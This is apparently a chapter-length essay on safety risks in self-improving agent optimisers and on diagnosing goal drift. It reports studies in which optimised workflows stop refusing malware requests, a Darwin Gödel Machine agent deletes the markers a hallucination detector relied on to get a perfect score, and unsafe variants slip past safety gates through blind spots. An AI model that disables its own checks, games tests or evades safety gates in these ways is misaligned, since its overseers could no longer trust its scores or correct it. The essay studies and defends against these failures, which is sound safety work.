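Prompts and memories affect an agent only through what the model reads, but code can act regardless of what the model decides. The model may ignore an instruction that forbids refunds above 100 dollars, whereas a line of code in the shop's refund tool can block such refunds every time. An optimiser that can edit the code can delete that line, and selection will favour the deletion if larger refunds bring more stars.

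Even when nothing is deleted, two pieces of code that each look harmless can cause harm together. If the program also contains the code that records or scores the agent's actions, a variant can raise its score by changing that code.

### Three attempts and a choice

Shao and colleagues tested whether optimising a workflow for ordinary programming would affect how an agent handles harmful requests. They used AFlow, the search over programs that call a model, with Qwen2.5-72B as the frozen model. AFlow started with a workflow that made a single call to produce an answer, and revised it over 20 iterations, scoring the results on problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. The researchers then gave RedCode-Gen's 160 requests for malicious code to the workflow that did best on HumanEval's test problems.

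| Workflow | Refusal rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single call, before optimisation | 36.3% | 54.4% |
| After 20 iterations | 5.6% | 83.1% |
| After 20 iterations, with a safety instruction | 13.1% | 77.5% |

Optimisation reduced the number of requests the model refused from 58 to 9. Its refusals were already a weak safeguard before optimisation, when it wrote working malware for more than half of the requests.

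The optimised workflow asks the model for three separate solutions, and a final ensemble step picks one. Shao and colleagues found that this step tends to prefer the more detailed solution. In one case, it picked working code for communicating with an attacker's server over an attempt that only printed messages simulating the contact. Preferring detail probably helps on HumanEval, where a fuller solution is more likely to handle unusual inputs. HumanEval contains no harmful requests, so its score did not directly select for or against refusals, and their decline looks like a correlated response to selection for coding performance.

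If the final step never picks a refusal when it has an alternative, the workflow refuses only when all three attempts do. If the attempts were also independent, choosing among them could by itself cut the refusal rate from 36.3% to $0.363^3 \approx 4.8\%$, close to the observed 5.6%. The match may be a coincidence, because Shao and colleagues ran the model at a temperature of 0.1, which makes repeated attempts very similar. If the three attempts always agreed, the refusal rate would stay at 36.3%, so other changes to the workflow may also have contributed. Running a single attempt with the optimised workflow's prompts would separate the effect of choosing among attempts from the effect of those other changes.

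An engineer who added the same ensemble by hand would presumably see the same loss of refusals. The experiment shows that a search for better programming performance can find such a design, but one search with one model can't show how often that happens.

Telling the ensemble to pay attention to safety reduced successful attacks only from 133 requests to 124. The instruction came late in the process, so if all three attempts contained malware, the ensemble had no safe answer to pick and would have had to write a refusal itself.

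### Tools that agents write and reuse

Some agents write small programs and save them for later tasks. To test whether this spreads security flaws, Shao and colleagues built 25 cases, each based on a different kind of vulnerability. In one, the agent first had to extract an archive into a folder, and could save a tool for the job. It then had to extract a second archive, which might contain a file path designed to overwrite a system file outside the folder. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the agent handled the second task safely.

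Averaged over eight models, 65.5% of cases were unsafe. In 34.5% the tool itself had a flaw, and in 31.0% the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 56%, and GPT-4o worst, at 76%, a difference of only five cases. (The paper's introduction gives a figure of over 76% for leading models, but the average in its results is lower.)

These failures come from carelessness, since an agent that extracts a malicious archive is still trying to do what the user asked but has overlooked a danger. The tests also didn't make rival tools compete for a score, so selection can't explain the flaws. Models may write insecure code at about this rate anyway. Comparing these agents with others that solved the second task from scratch would show whether reuse adds to the risk.

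Reusing a tool can cause problems when the setting changes. In one example, an agent wrote a tool that removed personal details such as names and phone numbers from customer data. The agent later used it on medical records, where the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients.

Agents were even less careful with other people's code. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects, producing 371 samples, and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. GPT-4o refused one sample. Qwen3-235B refused the most, at 7.3%, but it refused 69.0% when told to assess each project's safety first. This large increase suggests that the model could often recognise the danger but hadn't checked for it. A test on clean projects would show how many of the extra refusals were false alarms.

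### A perfect score from missing markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine goes further than AFlow because its agents edit the program they run on. Zhang and colleagues started it with a coding agent that could run commands and view or overwrite whole files. Its descendants could also view selected lines and replace short pieces of text. Some made several attempts at a problem and had another model pick the best, much like the ensemble AFlow produced.

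The score also rose on Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements carried over to another benchmark and another model. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never been tested on during the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent.

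The archive contributed to these gains by keeping agents that scored poorly. Twice in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, a child scored lower than its parent, and later descendants outscored both. A system that kept only improvements would have abandoned that lineage. But an agent with a hidden flaw also stays available as a parent, because every agent in the archive has some chance of being picked.

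Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of malicious behaviour in the agents, but they found a manipulated score in a separate experiment. In long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes falsely claimed to have used tools, for example by writing that it had run a set of tests and that all of them had passed. The researchers ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 150 rounds to see whether it could fix this.

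To detect invented tool use, the researchers had the agent's program insert special markers into the record whenever a tool actually ran. When Claude imitated a tool call in its own text, it tended to copy the markers too, so a marker in Claude's text suggested that the tool use was invented. Each agent worked on three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for showing no invented tool use and, if it showed none, up to one more for using tools in all its calls to the model. Its score was the average over the three tasks.

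Agent 96 in the archive scored 1.67 with real improvements, such as removing invented tool calls from the output. Agent 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, without solving the problem. Its code no longer inserted the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so Claude had none to copy and the detector found nothing.

It is hard to tell whether the model that made the change was trying to cheat. The new code records the same tool calls in a different format, with the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers", and could pass for routine tidying. The researchers had also hidden the functions that checked for markers, and a careless edit that happened to disable the detector would have received the same perfect score as a deliberate one. However, Zhang and colleagues say that such manipulation was more frequent when the agents could see the checking functions,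 though they don't say by how much. This suggests that at least some agents used what they read there.

Evolved programs also exploited their tests long before language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' accounts of such cases. In one, a program got a perfect score by deleting the files that contained the correct answers.

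Agent 114 could disable the detector because part of it was in code that agents were allowed to edit. An obvious remedy is to record tool use from outside the agent's program. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), which describes a later system built on this principle, warns that an agent may remove safety restrictions from its harness or bypass a task to get the answers directly. The system's safeguards are all in parts the agent can't modify. They include isolated environments, limits on network access, a check that rejects edits to anything except the harness, and a scan of the test records for reward hacking.

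*Hyperagents* (2026) builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine and expands what agents can edit. It combines the agent that performs tasks and the agent that writes modifications in a single editable program. A variant can therefore change how its descendants are produced, and they can inherit a bias in the mutation step.

### When a good score is out of date

A variant can also be safe when selected but become unsafe later. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks a user's permission before every protected action. An edit makes the program more efficient by having it store the result and check again only when the user's access token gets a new version number. The edited program passes every test. Then the service introduces delegated permission, so that one person's access depends on a grant from someone else. Cancelling the grant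 doesn't change the token's version number, so the program keeps acting on a permission that no longer exists.

The researchers had three models optimise programs for two tasks of this kind, then introduced new rules that none of the earlier tests had covered. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 became unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to block permitted actions instead. Qwen3 Coder's programs and the original program remained correct.

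The unsafe programs often survived because of their old scores. In a second study, the researchers ran 48 searches using components from the Darwin Gödel Machine and OpenEvolve, an open-source system for evolving code. When they ranked programs by stored scores, 22 searches were still selecting an unsafe program after 100 rounds, even though each had a correct one in its archive. In a matched comparison that ran for 60 rounds, rescoring the archive under the new rules eliminated the unsafe selections. On tests with new combinations of events, 3 of the 48 programs selected with rescoring were unsafe, compared with 25 without it.

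Many optimisers keep the current version if no proposed replacement passes the tests, even when the current version has failed them too, so a failure can persist after the tests detect it. In 14 cases where the current program and both proposals failed, this rule left an unsafe program running. Going back to the original program restored safety in all 14.

The version an edit starts from also matters. Of the same 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe after six rounds of editing the current version, compared with one when the original version was edited instead. A lineage can carry an old mistake forward even when the model editing it has been told about the failure. An agent can still be optimised after restarting from a sound version. In the main trials, systems that fully tested every version still cut running costs by more than 43%, excluding the cost of the tests.

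### Selecting luck

If scores are noisy enough, an optimiser may also keep changes that do nothing. *HarnessBank* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to prevent this, in which Claude Opus 4.8 edits the harness of a smaller frozen model, Qwen3.6-27B. A change can enter the archive only if, on a sample of tasks, the tests ran without technical faults, the new code was triggered at least once, and the improvement was larger than chance would readily produce.

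The last check compares the new harness with its parent on the same tasks. If $\delta_i$ is the difference between their average scores on task $i$, the system computes

$$z = \frac{\hat\Delta}{\hat\sigma_\delta/\sqrt n}$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the average of the differences, $\hat\sigma_\delta$ is their standard deviation and $n$ is the number of tasks. The change passes only if $z$ is at least 1.96. With 36 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, it would need to raise the success rate by 9.8 percentage points. About one useless change in 40 would still pass by luck, so Luo and colleagues also test the final harness on tasks that played no part in the search.

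An earlier version of the study, *Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* (2026), found that a rule based on a single run would accept a change with no real effect about 60% of the time. It says that a loop that relies on such feedback "drifts rather than compounds", meaning that changes build up without improving the agent. This resembles genetic drift, in which variants spread by chance. It doesn't imply a new goal, but it can alter an agent's behaviour through mutation bias.

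Luo and colleagues tested removing the $z$ threshold on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. Two useless changes then entered the archive, including one that had never been triggered. Under looser rules, the search also appeared to make progress in 62% to 76% of the rounds after real progress had stopped. It ran to its limit of 20 rounds, whereas the full system stopped after 10. In this test, the threshold shortened the search but made the final agent no better or worse.

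They also compared HarnessBank with the Darwin Gödel Machine, which has no such threshold. On a set of programming problems, the Darwin Gödel Machine picked an agent that had solved 73.3% of 15 tasks but solved only 53.3% when retested. On a set of maths problems, it picked a harness that scored 1.1 points lower than the original. On a third benchmark, it achieved a significant gain of 10.7 points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold, because the Darwin Gödel Machine had to use Qwen3.6-27B to propose changes, while HarnessBank used the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8.

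### Gains that don't carry over

Retesting a harness on the tasks used in the search can reveal a lucky score but not overfitting, because an overfitted harness really is better at those tasks, for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. In a deliberately severe test in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), a system used the same 20 examples to suggest changes and to decide which to accept. The average score on those examples rose by 24.4 points, but performance on 100 separate examples diverged from that score.

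The problem also occurs under less extreme conditions. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) found that gains were smaller on new tasks than on the tasks used for the search in 13 of 15 settings, and less than half as large in 8. Using a separate set of tasks to choose the final harness didn't close the gap.

More informative feedback may make overfitting worse. *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) studied harnesses that answer questions about videos. When the model proposing changes received little feedback, the harnesses scored 2.0 points higher on the validation questions than on new ones. The gap was 2.9 points when the model could read the records of earlier attempts and 3.2 when it could also see images. Models that could read the questions also quoted them in the harness code more often than chance would predict. This is a drawback of methods such as GEPA, which rely on detailed records to diagnose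 failures.

Overfitting isn't inevitable. In *Self-Harness* (2026), the final harnesses improved on both the tasks used to suggest changes and a second set of tasks, in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. But the second set also influenced which changes survived, because the system was meant to reject any change that helped one set at the expense of the other. The second set is therefore a weaker test for overfitting than tasks the search never used.

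These studies measured how well agents did their tasks. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) also measured whether the code that agents wrote could withstand known attacks. It concludes that optimising agents for function or security alone quietly sacrifices the other, but its results offer little support for this. When agents were selected only for working code, security rose by 3.3 points on the tasks used for selection and fell by 3.4 on tasks with unfamiliar kinds of flaw. Each set had 30 tasks, so both changes amount to about one task. On a second benchmark, security rose by one task and fell by two. The paper also notes that better harnesses often improved function and security together, so the correlation between these traits helped the designer.

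The researchers have better evidence that security gains can fail to carry over to unfamiliar tasks. They scored a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine on both function and security, and it became 20 points more secure on the tasks used for selection but no more secure on unfamiliar ones. Their own system, which treats security as a separate objective and keeps general improvements apart from benchmark-specific ones, gained 36.6 points on the selection tasks and 20 on the unfamiliar ones. A team that tested only on the selection tasks would have seen a large improvement in both systems, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain would have disappeared when users brought a new kind of problem.

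## Has the agent's goal changed, or only its behaviour?

When an agent's refusal rate, ratings or security score shifts, the team still has to find out whether the agent's goal has changed, because a repair based on the wrong diagnosis can do harm. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that predicts the results of its possible actions and picks the result it values most. Better predictions help such a system make fewer mistakes, but if it values the wrong results, they also help it reach them. Similarly, better access to order data would help a shop agent that misreads orders, but if the agent is chasing ratings, the same access would help it find more customers to please.

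With a frozen model, a new goal has to come from the harness. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found evidence that a model repeatedly takes its goal from its text as it works, instead of carrying one fixed goal forward. They had a frozen coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, write programs from a list of sub-tasks in its prompt. The model appeared to re-read the list often, compare it with the code so far and pick what remained. Partway through, the researchers changed what some of its attention heads (parts that fetch information from earlier text) found in the list. The model then wrote code for the substituted sub-task about 94% of the time.

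If larger aims work the same way, an optimiser can give an agent a new goal just by rewriting its text. But these sub-tasks were short and stated explicitly in the prompt, so the result may not extend to an aim that spans hundreds of conversations.

### Four explanations for one refund

Suppose that after thirty rounds of selection the shop's agent gives refunds to customers who haven't asked for them. Its instructions may now state a new goal, such as five-star ratings. It may instead have picked up a shortcut from its stored examples and now answer angry messages with refunds. It may have lost a skill because a rewrite dropped the line explaining that a "delayed" parcel isn't lost, so it refunds parcels that are still on their way. Or the model may always have tended to give in to upset people, and the warmer wording of the new instructions brings this out.

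Each explanation predicts something different once the shop makes a change.

| Explanation | Refunds stop raising ratings, but vouchers still do | The shop edits the text | The shop removes the refund tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| New end | Agent switches to vouchers | Refunds stop when the shop deletes the sentence about stars | Agent finds other ways to raise ratings |
| Learned shortcut | Refunds continue | Refunds stop when the shop deletes the examples | Agent has no substitute for refunds |
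| Lost skill | Refunds continue, but only for delayed parcels | Refunds stop when the shop restores the missing line | Agent still tells customers that delayed parcels are lost |
| Existing tendency | Refunds continue wherever customers are upset | Refunds fall when the shop restores the cooler wording | Agent gives way on other things, such as return deadlines |

The ratings test works only if the agent can learn that refunds no longer raise ratings. An agent that pursues ratings but hasn't noticed the change will keep giving refunds. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the general problem. People can usually guess what an animal wants, so they can infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, they are unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, and many combinations of the two could explain the same action.

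Several explanations can be true at once. For example, selection might have kept the warm wording because it brings out the model's tendency to give in. Running the evolved harness with another developer's model would help separate the harness's effect from the model's. Refunds that come from the stored examples should mostly persist, while those that depend on the first model's tendencies may disappear.

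An existing tendency can easily look like a goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model navigate small grid mazes to a goal square. Some mazes contained a key that opened nothing. The agent reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs, but it picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally good routes, one of which had a useless key, it collected the key in 67.3% of runs. The model had probably been trained on many puzzles in which keys matter, but someone who counted only the keys might conclude that collecting them was one of the agent's goals.

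### What counts as a goal

Some philosophers hold that a system has whatever goals best predict its behaviour. This view draws on Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises Dennett as holding that there is no observer-independent truth about whether something is a goal-directed agent, only about how well that description models it. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) add that such a view lets very simple creatures have beliefs and desires, without requiring consciousness or intelligence.

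*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turns the idea into a number. For a single choice among $n$ actions, its measure comes to

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U}\ \mathrm{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi'(a) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ gives the agent's actual probability of each action $a$, and $U$ is the candidate goal. $\Pi_U$ contains the policies that are as random as possible for each level of $U$ they achieve. The measure is how much better the best of these policies predicts the agent's actions than random guessing does. If the shop agent can give either a refund or an explanation, and always gives the refund, it scores $\log 2 = 0.69$ for the goal of raising ratings, provided that refunds bring better ratings. If it gives refunds 80% of the time it scores 0.19, and if it chooses by tossing a coin it scores 0. It gets the same scores for the goal of giving refunds,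 so the measure can't separate the two goals until the agent faces a case in which a refund would lower its rating.

Even extensive observation leaves some uncertainty. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how well anyone can predict an agent's actions in new settings from its behaviour alone, assuming the agent is guided by a model of the world.

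Others hold that a goal must be something inside the system. Sen Sharma and colleagues take three conditions from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning: the goal must exist before the action, be achievable by different means, and persist until the action is complete. They found a representation of the next sub-task that meets all three on theories that let an agent recompute its goal at every step, but not on theories that require a single state to last throughout. Arghal and colleagues think looking inside matters because an agent may behave well when that serves a wrong goal, or fail at the right one because it lacks the ability.

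A representation isn't enough by itself, though. A model presumably represents star ratings whenever its prompt mentions them, even if it is only answering a question about them. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) treats whether ChatGPT has internal representations and whether it has dispositions to act as separate questions.

A sceptic could say that goal language adds nothing to an accurate description of behaviour. Anyone can check the claim "The agent gives unasked refunds in 30% of complaints" without a theory of mind. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) come close to this position in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively because any measure only reflects how well a chosen formal model fits the system. One difficulty they raise is how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs towards cheese might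 want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. The shop agent might likewise want five stars, contented customers or shorter arguments. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) takes a milder position. It accepts goal language as a convenient shorthand, but recommends paying attention to how these systems work before describing them in human terms.

The shop can't predict from the sceptic's list of past refunds what the agent will do when it loses the refund tool. The hypothesis that the agent pursues ratings does give a prediction, and if that prediction fails, the shop should drop the hypothesis. People who disagree about what goals are can still agree on this test, since a sceptic can treat a successful hypothesis as a short summary of behaviour in many settings.

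### Why a good score doesn't reveal the goal

In the standard demonstration, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained video-game agents to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ran past it to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to collect it.

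This is called goal misgeneralisation: an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong end. Bayes' rule shows why more success in training doesn't help to identify the goal. Let $R$ be the intended goal, $R'$ a rival and $\tau$ a record of behaviour. Then

$$\frac{P(R' \mid \tau)}{P(R \mid \tau)} = \frac{P(\tau \mid R')}{P(\tau \mid R)} \times \frac{P(R')}{P(R)}$$

If both goals lead to the same actions in every situation the score covers, the first fraction on the right is 1. The odds then stay at their starting value, however long the record or high the score.

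Frozen models can show the same ambiguity. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave the language model Gopher a prompt with ten worked examples, in each of which the model had to ask for the values of two unknown letters and then work out a sum. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering. Shah and colleagues describe its unintended goal as asking at least one question before answering. This counts as goal misgeneralization under their definition, which requires only that the model can do the intended task and that its behaviour fits another goal. The behaviour could equally be a learned shortcut, because the model showed no sign of trying different means to the same end. An optimiser that selects examples by score could build a similar ambiguity into a harness.

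### Measuring drift in a simulated fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents would keep to an assigned goal over a long session. Each agent managed an imaginary fund's portfolio. Its prompt told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held, and no stock served both goals. Each step represented three months, in which the agent received a budget and market news and could buy and sell stocks. The researchers adopted Dennett's intentional stance and made no claims about the agents' internal states.

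They scored drift in two ways:

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e), \qquad GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_e - \psi_b)$$

$\phi$ is the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks that served its assigned goal. $\psi$ is the share of its final portfolio that still served the other goal. The subscript $e$ marks the test, and $b$ marks a baseline run without pressure or earlier holdings. If an agent invests 80% of its budget correctly in the baseline and 60% in the test, its action score is 0.2. The inaction score applies only when the agent has first spent time on the other goal and should then sell what it bought.

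Because the scores can't go below zero, chance alone makes their average positive. If test runs differed from their baselines only by normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average score would be about 0.04.

In one setting, critical news and emails from stakeholders pushed the agent towards the other goal for 30 steps, without ordering it to switch. With a prompt that simply stated the goal, action scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A stronger prompt, which called the stated goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the alternative, reduced drift significantly in every case. Some of the original drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since a fund manager told to maximise profits might still care about the fund's reputation. Messages that appealed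 to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty were best at shifting the agent, which suggests they drew on tendencies from the models' training.

In another setting, the prompt told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached $5 billion and then to minimise emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. They failed to sell old stocks more often than they bought wrong ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drift score for its actions never rose above zero in 240 runs, with profit phases of up to 64 steps. But it had scored above 0.9 under pressure with the weaker profit prompt, so no single figure describes how well it kept to a goal.

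To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues then replaced the first phase with filler text of the same length. This mostly produced much less drift, so distance from the prompt explained little. When they replaced the agent's earlier turns with random text, drift increased with the number of such turns. They suggest that agents copy the pattern of their previous behaviour, though most of the supporting correlations weren't statistically significant.

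The random-text test also shows that the scores measure drift in behaviour, not necessarily in goals. An agent that copied the random text would never call its trading tools, so it would get the maximum drift score without having a new goal. The agents' own statements give a little more evidence about their goals. When asked for its goal at the end, GPT-4o mini named a different or mixed one in most runs. Such statements need checking against what the agents do, since bidders in the contract arena had excused their deceptions as ordinary bargaining.

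### Continuing another agent's drift

Those four models are now mainly of historical interest. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with an even more explicit prompt and newer models, which have also since been superseded. They scored drift by the current portfolio, from 0 if all of it served the assigned goal to 1 if none did, so an agent could improve its score by correcting earlier mistakes. GPT-4o mini drifted again, but the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

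They then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had them continue it for ten steps. Several models that had resisted the pressure now drifted too. All of them continued the same record, so another record might have produced a different ranking.

In the goal-reversal test, the same model ran both phases. It pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers rewrote the original system prompt to demand low emissions, without announcing the change. The model ran for ten more steps under pressure to keep seeking profit. It counted as having adopted the new goal if its average drift from the profit goal exceeded 0.8, equivalent to holding over 80% of a fully invested portfolio in low-emission stocks. An agent that took three steps to notice the change and then switched completely would average only 0.7, so it would not count. This had little effect on the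 results, because the models nearly always followed one goal or the other throughout.

A third test put a profit goal in the system prompt and a contrary request in a user's message.

| Model | Continues GPT-4o mini's record | Goal reversal | Contrary request from a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returns to assigned goal | Adopts new goal | Always follows system prompt |
| Qwen3-235B | Takes over the drift | Keeps old goal | Second only to the GPT models in following system prompt |
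| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Takes over the drift | Adopts new goal | Usually follows user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Some drift | Keeps old goal | Usually follows user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually identifies the goal but pursues it imperfectly | Usually adopts new goal | Follows system prompt more often |

Qwen followed its system prompt fairly well when a user's request conflicted with it, but not when its own record did. Gemini did the opposite. A team that ran only one of these tests could therefore misjudge how firmly an agent holds a goal.

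An agent that seems to keep its old goal may still be seeking profit, or it may only be repeating earlier purchases. One published transcript from Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits the first explanation better. When some of its usual stocks were unavailable, the agent ranked the others by forecast growth and bought the top two. However, this is only one transcript, and the agent could have been copying the procedure of ranking by growth.

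Other cases look more like misunderstanding. After a long emissions phase, several models named the profit goal correctly and invested new money accordingly, but kept their old low-emission stocks. Menon and colleagues call this goal drift because the prompt required the agents to use their whole budget. But in one run, Qwen identified the stocks it should sell and then kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders", which suggests it misunderstood what it was allowed to do. In the pressure test with an inherited record, GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently only when the prompt explicitly included existing investments in the budget.

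The results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the prompt told agents to put insured patients first, while messages urged them to prioritise by medical need. Most models given GPT-4o mini's record went back to following the prompt, and only Qwen showed notable drift. Drift here meant treating the sickest patients first, so a high drift score does not show whether the new behaviour is worse.

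### Applying the tests to evolved agents

Agents in both studies drifted without selection, because of pressure and their own records. Evolved agents may drift for the same reasons, so before blaming selection for the refunds, the shop should test its original and evolved instructions in equally long sessions with equally angry customers. Only a difference in refunds between the two would need a further explanation.

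Goal reversal can test what the evolved text has added. The shop would copy the original harness, the evolved harness and harnesses from a neutral control, then change only the sentence that states the goal, leaving the advice, notes and tools alone. The new sentence might ask the agent to keep refund costs as low as the policy allows. Suppose the agent adopts the new goal in 90% of trials with the original harness, 85% with the neutral ones and 55% with the evolved one. If the pattern held across several lineages, mutation bias would explain about 5 points of the 35-point fall and selection about 30. The shop should first look for advice that contradicts the new sentence, such as "always offer unhappy customers a refund", because an agent that follows such advice is only obeying its text.

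Running each harness with a different log would help to locate the cause of the refunds. If the original harness starts giving refunds when it continues the evolved agent's log, the log is causing them. If the evolved harness gives refunds with an empty log, its instructions or code are causing them.

### When to call it goal drift

A team can decide whether the term is justified in five steps.

1. Compare the evolved agent with the original and with neutral controls, in fresh sessions. If the difference is no larger than the variation between runs, there is no lasting drift to explain.
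2. Restore any missing information and check that the agent can still do the assigned task. If the behaviour disappears, the agent had lost a skill.
3. Read the harness for a new end. If a sentence names one, and deleting it restores the old behaviour, "goal drift" is justified and the team knows where it came from.
4. If no sentence does, block the agent's usual means, and separately make those means stop serving the suspected end. Use situations that the fitness score never covered, and make sure the agent can learn what has changed and has other means available. "Goal drift" is justified if the agent keeps finding new ways to reach the same end, and if that end predicts its choices better than the assigned goal or a fixed habit does.
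5. Give the original agent the same tone, pressure and records. If it pursues the same end, the model already had the tendency and selection may only have brought it out.

If the agent doesn't meet the standard in step 3 or step 4, or the team can't run the tests, the accurate term is behavioural drift.

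## Can selection favour agents that only appear safe?

When a team adds a safety gate to an optimiser, the gate becomes part of fitness. If a variant's score would earn it $s$ copies, and $g$ is 1 when it passes the gate and 0 when it fails, it leaves

$$w = g \times s$$

copies. The formula has no term for whether the variant is safe. An unsafe variant that passes leaves as many copies as a safe one with the same score.

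Suppose the shop tests each new version of its instructions in 50 simulated chats in which customers ask for refunds that the policy forbids, and rejects any version that grants one. A version that grants such refunds 6% of the time will pass all 50 chats with probability $0.94^{50}$, or about 5%.

### How often an unsafe variant gets through

A 5% chance looks small, but an optimiser tries many variants. If a generation contains 20 unsafe variants and the gate misses each with probability 5%, the probability that at least one passes is

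$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

With another 20 unsafe variants in each of the next two generations, it rises to $1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%$.

These figures assume that misses are independent, which may not hold for 20 rewrites of the same parent, because they share most of their text. In the extreme case, all 20 have the same flaw, and the gate detects it in every variant or in none. There is then only a 5% chance per generation that any variant passes, but if one passes, all 20 do. On average, one unsafe variant per generation gets through whether the misses are independent or fully correlated.

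That variant still has to win on its score. In the shop it often will, because customers like refunds.

### Lucky misses and inherited blind spots

The long-run effect of a miss depends on whether copies inherit the ability to pass. Suppose safe variants always pass and unsafe ones pass with probability $m$. Suppose also that an unsafe variant that passes leaves $1+a$ copies for every copy that a safe one leaves. The ratio of unsafe to safe variants then changes each round by a factor of

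$$m(1+a)$$

If misses are random and $m$ is 0.05, unsafe variants spread only if they leave more than 20 times as many copies as safe ones. Otherwise they dwindle, because their descendants have to pass the gate again. A single line of unsafe variants has a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing three gates in a row. Rewriting keeps producing new unsafe variants, so a few are usually present, but they don't take over. This holds only if the system retests its survivors. If it never repeats the test, an unsafe variant that passes once by chance can remain a parent indefinitely.

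Now suppose the simulated customers never give an order number. One version of the instructions tells the agent to apply the policy strictly when there is no order number, and to be generous otherwise. It passes every time, and so does every copy that keeps the sentence. For this variant $m$ is 1, so any advantage in copying is enough for it to spread. If it starts as one variant among 80 safe ones and leaves 10% more copies per round, it will match them in number after about 46 rounds.

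A gate with an average miss rate of 5% might miss each unsafe variant on 5% of runs, or it might miss the same 5% of unsafe variants on every run. Only the second kind of gate lets a hidden flaw accumulate. Running the gate several times on the same unsafe variants shows which kind it is.

The rewriting model can make blind spots more common. If it reads about failures at the gate, as GEPA's rewriting model does with failed tasks, it may deliberately write an exception that fits the test cases, so the exception need not arise by chance. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) similarly contrasts the random mutations of biology with the strongly directed changes that AI systems would make when designing their own descendants.

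### Fresh tests, more tests and weaker selection

New test customers, some of whom give order numbers, would expose the shop's problem version. New cases help less if they all leave out the same situation. For example, if one language model writes every customer and none of them threatens to sue, an agent that gives in only to legal threats will pass every new batch.

A second test helps a great deal if its misses are independent of the first test's. In the last row of this table, 2% of unsafe variants escape both tests for the same reason, and the remaining misses are independent.

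| Gate | Chance that one unsafe variant passes | At least one of 20 passes | At least one of 60 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 5% | 64% | 95% |
| Two independent tests | 0.25% | 5% | 14% |
| Two tests with a shared blind spot | 2.1% | 34% | 72% |

A third test with the same blind spot would barely improve on the last row, because the 2% would escape it too.

Weaker selection on ratings gives the shop more time. If the order-number habit brought 1% more copies instead of 10%, it would still spread, but it would need about 440 rounds to match the safe variants. Trying fewer variants also helps. If a generation contains five unsafe variants instead of 20, the chance that the gate misses at least one falls from 64% to 23%. Loosening the gate would reduce the advantage of hidden flaws over obvious ones, but only by letting the obvious ones through.

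### Luck, habit and deception

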